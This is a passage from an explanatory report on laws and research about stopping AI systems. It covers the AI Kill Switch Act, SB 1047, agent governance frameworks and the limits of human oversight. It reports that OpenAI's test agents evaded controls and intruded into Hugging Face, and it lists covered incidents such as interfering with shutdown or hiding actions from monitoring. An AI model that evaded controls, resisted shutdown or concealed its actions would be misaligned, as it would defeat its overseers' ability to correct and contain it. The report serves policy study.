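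It is uncertain whether California law would require the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm, and the intrusion caused none of these. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents evaded controls during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, so it is arguable whether this category applies.

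| Law | Who can bring about a stop | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission, by a request with fines behind it | Necessity, or an evaluation that raises serious concern |
| Korea, informatization act | The company, when an agency asks | The agency's request |
| Vietnam, AI law | The company, or an authority | A serious incident |
| China, interim measures | The company, or an authority | Unlawful content or use, or a serious violation |
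| California SB 53 | Nobody under this law | A report only |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody under this law | A report only |

### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, but it did not become law. Before training a very large model, developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training and halting every copy and modified version they controlled. They would also have had to state the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, and to take into account that it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

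The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies "controlled by" a developer, because nobody can promise to shut down downloaded weights on other people's computers, so those copies were left uncovered. The bill partly filled this gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. It therefore covered two of the places where someone can halt an agent, the model and the cloud host.

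Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The setting does matter, since a small model that runs a power grid can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But a shutdown duty based only on the setting would miss general-purpose agents, which can move between settings within minutes.

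### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The sponsor's draft of 13 July covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

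Such companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after any of the following "covered incidents":

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
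- The system hides its abilities or actions from monitoring.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the government's order, as officials would have no switch of their own. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by limiting access or disabling one ability. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records and notify users where practicable. It would then have to confirm that it had complied, a step the Holland Park incident showed to be important, and officials would verify this themselves.

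A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. The draft sets no time limit on an order and no standard for lifting one.

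#### The case for and against

Supporters of a bill to require an AI kill switch argue that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that the government needs clear authority to stop it. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a way to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. In August, Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) added that advanced models were already breaking into other companies' systems.

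Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gives the main counterarguments in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a computer intrusion, and more likely to misuse the power. He also fears a false baseline of safety, because companies might meet the legal minimum and then stop competing to be safer. Reason compares the bill to the years of approvals and paperwork that, in its view, held back commercial drones in the United States.

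The comparison with drones is weak because the bill would not require approval before release. Thierer is only partly right about speed. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of an order, so a government can act quickly when it knows which company to order. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew which company to order, and an order would have come too late for Hugging Face.

The June episode gives some grounds for fearing misuse, but it also supports the bill. The government stopped two models under a general export law without publishing a finding. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a defined type of incident, a report to Congress and a route to court. Amazon's discovery would probably not have qualified, because the bill excludes testing. However, the bill would not repeal the export powers, so officials could still use those less demanding powers instead. Kessler told Congress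 in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the bill excludes testing and the breach began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill also requires that the company offer the system to others, which OpenAI had not done. The breach might therefore fall outside the bill even if the test stopped being a controlled one when the agents reached the internet.

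The bill's requirement that companies be able to shut down their models would add little for hosted models, since Anthropic showed in June that it could already do so. Settling who may order a stop, and how, would change more. The bill would do almost nothing to control models whose weights can be downloaded, although officials would have to consider how companies distribute weights when deciding which systems to cover.

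#### Status in December 2026

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists twelve cosponsors by October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it.

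Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Republican senator planned a separate kill-switch bill, but that senators expected no quick progress on any AI bill. In a blog post, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*, Mark (2026) claims that the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up consideration of his bill. If so, the bill was delayed but not defeated.

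The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump could veto a bill, and he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings where both parties are interested but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

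The accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. One of its sponsors proposed in November to preserve more protective state laws.

### How much stopping law there is

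Perez examined forty documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping an AI system in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

Perez tests national laws, international texts and companies' own policies against his four questions about stopping. His figure of seven in forty is therefore a share of all these documents, not of countries or statutes. A voluntary framework cannot count as binding, however good its advice on shutdown. Perez also distinguishes duties to report, assess or disclose, which are typical of US state laws, from a power to interrupt a running system. He finds no US law specific to AI that grants such a power, and no leading developer's safety framework that provides for halting a model already in use.

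The survey covers AI governance, so it leaves out powers that governments have under other laws. The June order came from export law, and the duty to be able to cancel a trading algorithm's orders comes from financial law. These laws can fill gaps, but their limits reflect the other purposes they were written for. Export law let the US government act against foreigners' access to a model, but it offered no obvious way to deal with an American whose agent was out of control.

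### Advice for companies that run agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more practical advice than most of the statutes. Its *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 before agents were common, advises organisations to have ways to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that do not perform as intended, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. In January 2026 CAISI, which is part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how well people can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The shop manager still faced that problem after she had stopped the agent, because stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done.

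Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, give each agent its own identity, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to test agents before use, introduce them gradually, monitor them and have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. For risky tasks such as running code, the framework suggests a closed environment with little access to networks and data.

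Following this advice would have prevented most of the shop's loss. The agent could have proposed a price cut, but it would have needed the manager's approval to put a script on the server. With its own identity, the agent would have left its name on every booking, and the manager could have found the advertisements in minutes. However, someone must answer the agent's requests, and if it asked for approval forty times a day, the manager might soon approve them without reading them.

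## Whether people can do the watching and stopping

A manager who approves an agent's requests without reading them complies with a rule that requires human approval but prevents no harm. To prevent harm, an overseer has to stay attentive, notice a fault, judge it correctly, act in time and have the authority to act. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

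### Staying attentive

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

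Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although nobody has fully explained it in more than 75 years. According to the background summary in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, or sooner when the task is hard, and half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Changing the watch every two hours would therefore come too late to prevent most of it. Watching Mackworth's dial was duller than working in most control rooms, so the timings may not apply exactly there.

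A watcher's detection rate can fall for two reasons. The watcher may become worse at telling a fault from normal operation (lower sensitivity) or may demand stronger evidence before reporting a fault (a stricter criterion). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) uses signal detection theory to distinguish the two. The table gives an invented example.

| | Faults detected | False alarms |
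|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 1% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 1% |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | about 0.2% |

Reduced sensitivity and a stricter criterion probably need different remedies. A rest or a clearer display might restore sensitivity, while a manager could relax the criterion by no longer criticising staff for false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that common laboratory tasks often produce too few false alarms to tell the two causes apart. Much of this research therefore shows that people miss more as time passes, but not which remedy would help.

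### Noticing a rare fault

When faults are rare, even a fully alert overseer can make far more needless interventions than justified ones. Suppose a system makes 1 fault in 10,000 outputs, and the person checking them detects 80% of faults and wrongly stops 1% of sound outputs. In 10,000 outputs, this person catches 0.8 faults on average and stops 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 sound outputs, which is about 125 needless interventions for each justified one.

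| Arrangement | Faults caught | Needless interventions per justified one |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 80% | 125 |
| Detection improves to 99% | 99% | 101 |
| The checker adopts the stricter criterion above | 60% | 33 |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 80% | 12.5 |
| A second person must confirm each intervention | 64% | 1.6 |
| Faults are 100 times as common | 80% | 1.2 |

Better detection hardly changes the ratio, because nearly all the needless interventions come from the huge number of sound outputs. Requiring a second person to confirm each intervention reduces needless interventions most, but the pair catches fewer faults than one person alone, since either can let a fault through. The calculation assumes the two people make mistakes independently.

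Someone who checks 500 outputs a day would encounter a fault about once in 20 working days and intervene needlessly five times a day. After a few weeks, most people would start to demand stronger evidence before intervening. That is a reasonable response to so many false alarms, but in the example it doubles the share of faults that are missed, from 20% to 40%.

People can also get worse at finding things when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. An overseer who detects 80% of faults in a training course with many faults may therefore detect a smaller share at work, where faults are rarer.

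### Judging the output correctly

An overseer who sees a wrong answer from an automated system may still accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust such systems too much. In a randomised crossover study from 2023, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, so the clinicians could still have made fewer errors in total with AI than without it.

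Programming is convenient for studying this problem because researchers can establish whether code works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, or code that passed those checks despite a "silent" fault. Each participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their gaze, pulse and on-screen actions.

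Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed but often missed the silent faults, even when they were highly confident in their judgement. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misinterpreted evidence of it.

Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates refunds but drops the cents. If the automatic checks use only whole euros, the program passes. A reviewer won't find the fault by running the same checks again, but will find it by entering €19.99. Choosing that test requires thinking about how this particular program could go wrong, which takes more effort than confirming that it runs.

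Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had noticed their own lack of scrutiny only after something visibly went wrong. One recalled that a reference to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Another said a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes", "no" and "fix this". A company that measures oversight by counting clicks or approvals may therefore be counting actions that people took without scrutinizing anything.

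The experiment was small, and its participants met faults far more often than someone overseeing a reliable system would. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on oversight is disconnected from what overseers do at work, because it either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people must also supervise agents while they are running. This would let an overseer see how an agent reached its result and stop the agent before it did something irreversible. But it requires attention over long periods, which the vigilance research suggests people cannot sustain.

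Overseers may also lose the skill they need to judge the system. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes during the same period may have contributed to the drop.

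### Acting in time

The best evidence on how quickly people respond comes from automated driving. Takeover time runs from the warning or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives an average of 2.72 seconds for a set of 520 such times, with individual results from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

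Much of this range reflects how long the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also summarise an earlier review that compared the time available with the time drivers took:

| Time available | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

A fast takeover may therefore be due more to the urgency of the situation than to the driver's skill. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers also responded faster if they had no phone or other device in their hands, had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, or received a warning they could hear or feel. They found no consistent effect of age.

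Takeovers outside the laboratory can look quicker. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers who expected to intervene, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. In the studies for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures, the mean was typically 1.123 times the median, because a few long times pull it up. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for such skewed data, with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, the result is as follows:

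| Share of drivers who have responded | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s | 87 m |
| 95% | 5.4 s | 193 m |
| 99% | 7.4 s | 268 m |

In this model, only about 1 driver in 600 would need more than the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before the car starts to stop by itself. But Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the 2019 analysis measured how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it. *Highly automated driving* examined which drivers avoid a collision during a takeover and found that working memory mattered most, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

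Liang and colleagues find that results improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when they have far too much. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. The review suggests that cars could predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, but says this needs more research.

Overseers in other fields may well take longer to intervene than drivers, who are already at the wheel of the vehicle that needs intervention. A remote assistant or a power grid dispatcher may first have to work out which system has the problem.

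### Having the authority to act

Participants in these experiments were free to intervene, so the results show little about overseers who need permission. Perez provides some indirect evidence from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He analysed 1,213 incidents from 2003 to 2026, after excluding cases in which AI was incidental.

In 972 of the incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts only interruptions as stops, not apologies, later repairs or withdrawals after the harm was done. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still counts the incident as one with no stop.

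Institutions caused most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off within the system.

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not, as at Davis station. These cases come closest to a failure of oversight, but Perez's categories do not distinguish people who noticed nothing from people who misjudged the danger or were afraid to act.

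In the other 632 cases, a stop was possible in principle, but something necessary was missing. Perez classes the gap as legal in 506 of them, meaning the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or require their use. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. In the remaining 126 cases, someone would first have had to develop the technology.

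| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The pattern reverses for physical harm, where the technical means were usually missing. It also reverses for agentic systems, which for Perez include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. He finds 5 legal gaps and 30 technical ones in this category. A law that lets officials order a stop would therefore do little for most of these systems unless someone also built a way to stop them.

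Of the 30 technical gaps, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about software agents. Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. His data come from a May 2026 copy of the database, so they do not include the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

### How far the incident figures can be trusted

The database contains only reported incidents, and news outlets rarely cover a stop that prevents harm. If the database had missed 1,000 such stops, the true share of incidents without a stop would be 972 of 2,213, or 44%. The 80% figure therefore applies only to the database and is not the chance that no one will stop a harmful AI system.

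Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the incidents independently. They agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by his own judgement or by rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of 5.

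The division between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from such content on online platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. But platforms also lack a reliable way to screen it in advance, so one could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

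Perez tested part of this problem. A rule based on the same instruction decided 78 of the 506 legal cases, and counting those as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. But the models also applied the instruction themselves, and both mentioned it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would be 257 of 632, or 41%, and most gaps would be technical. The instruction may not have been decisive in all of those cases, but the claim that the missing element is mostly legal depends on accepting Perez's view of AI-generated content.

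This objection applies less to the findings on physical harm and agentic systems, because little of the disputed content falls into those groups. But the numbers are small, Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

### Whether oversight duties shift the blame

If people often cannot do what an oversight rule requires, the rule may mainly determine who gets blamed. Ben Green made this criticism in 2022 in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security that helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. A human operator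 can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the company that built the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates both concerns. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road at night, while the car's safety operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before, which was too late for any driver to respond.

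Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so the operator had to watch alone for long periods. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to deal with operators' complacency as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

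The operator was the only person convicted. She was partly to blame, since she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given one person a task that research since the 1940s had shown people do badly.

Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that choice and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works, with both subject to public review. He did not conclude that governments should simply remove the human overseer.

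### Designing and testing oversight

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from poorly designed jobs, and that organisations can improve overseers' training, interfaces, workload and authority. Gaube and colleagues take this approach. They treat oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. They also warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting outputs quickly.

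Each of the weaknesses described above suggests something that an organisation could change and measure. The table gives some examples.

| Weakness | Possible change | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Shorter watches | Compare detection at the start and end of a watch |
| False alarms wear people down | A second check before costly interventions | Count needless interventions and missed faults |
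| Reviewers trust the system too much | Reviewers record their own answer first | Count the wrong outputs they accept |
| People respond too slowly | Clearer alarms, fewer systems per person | Time the slowest responses as well as the average |
| Staff fear the consequences of stopping | Written permission to stop without asking | Hold an unannounced drill |

Testing how well an overseer detects faults is difficult when faults are rare. An overseer who checks 500 outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is faulty, would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to encounter 100 faults. An organisation can speed up the test by planting known faults. If the overseer finds 80 of 100 planted faults, the true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 72% and 88%.

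However, planted faults can make the result look too good. Adding 100 of them to 10,000 outputs makes faults about 100 times as common, and people find common faults more easily. Spreading them over 100,000 outputs would be more realistic but take most of a year. Also, people can plant only the faults they have thought of, and the silent faults that cause the most trouble may be ones nobody expected.

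Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who monitors a system, what they can see, what they may do and when they should do it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might have left the work to the other. The template seems to help expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

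The two sides agree on some points. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Elish, and accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and turn overseers into scapegoats. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need limits built in before deployment.

The main disagreement is about what to do when nobody has shown that the oversight works. Green argues that a government agency should not use the algorithm until it has evidence that the oversight works. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do where meaningful oversight is not achievable. Green's approach would delay some useful systems, because good evidence on rare faults can take years to collect. Without such a condition, though, an organisation can put a system into use with an untested overseer and discover only after the first serious accident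 that nobody could have done the job.
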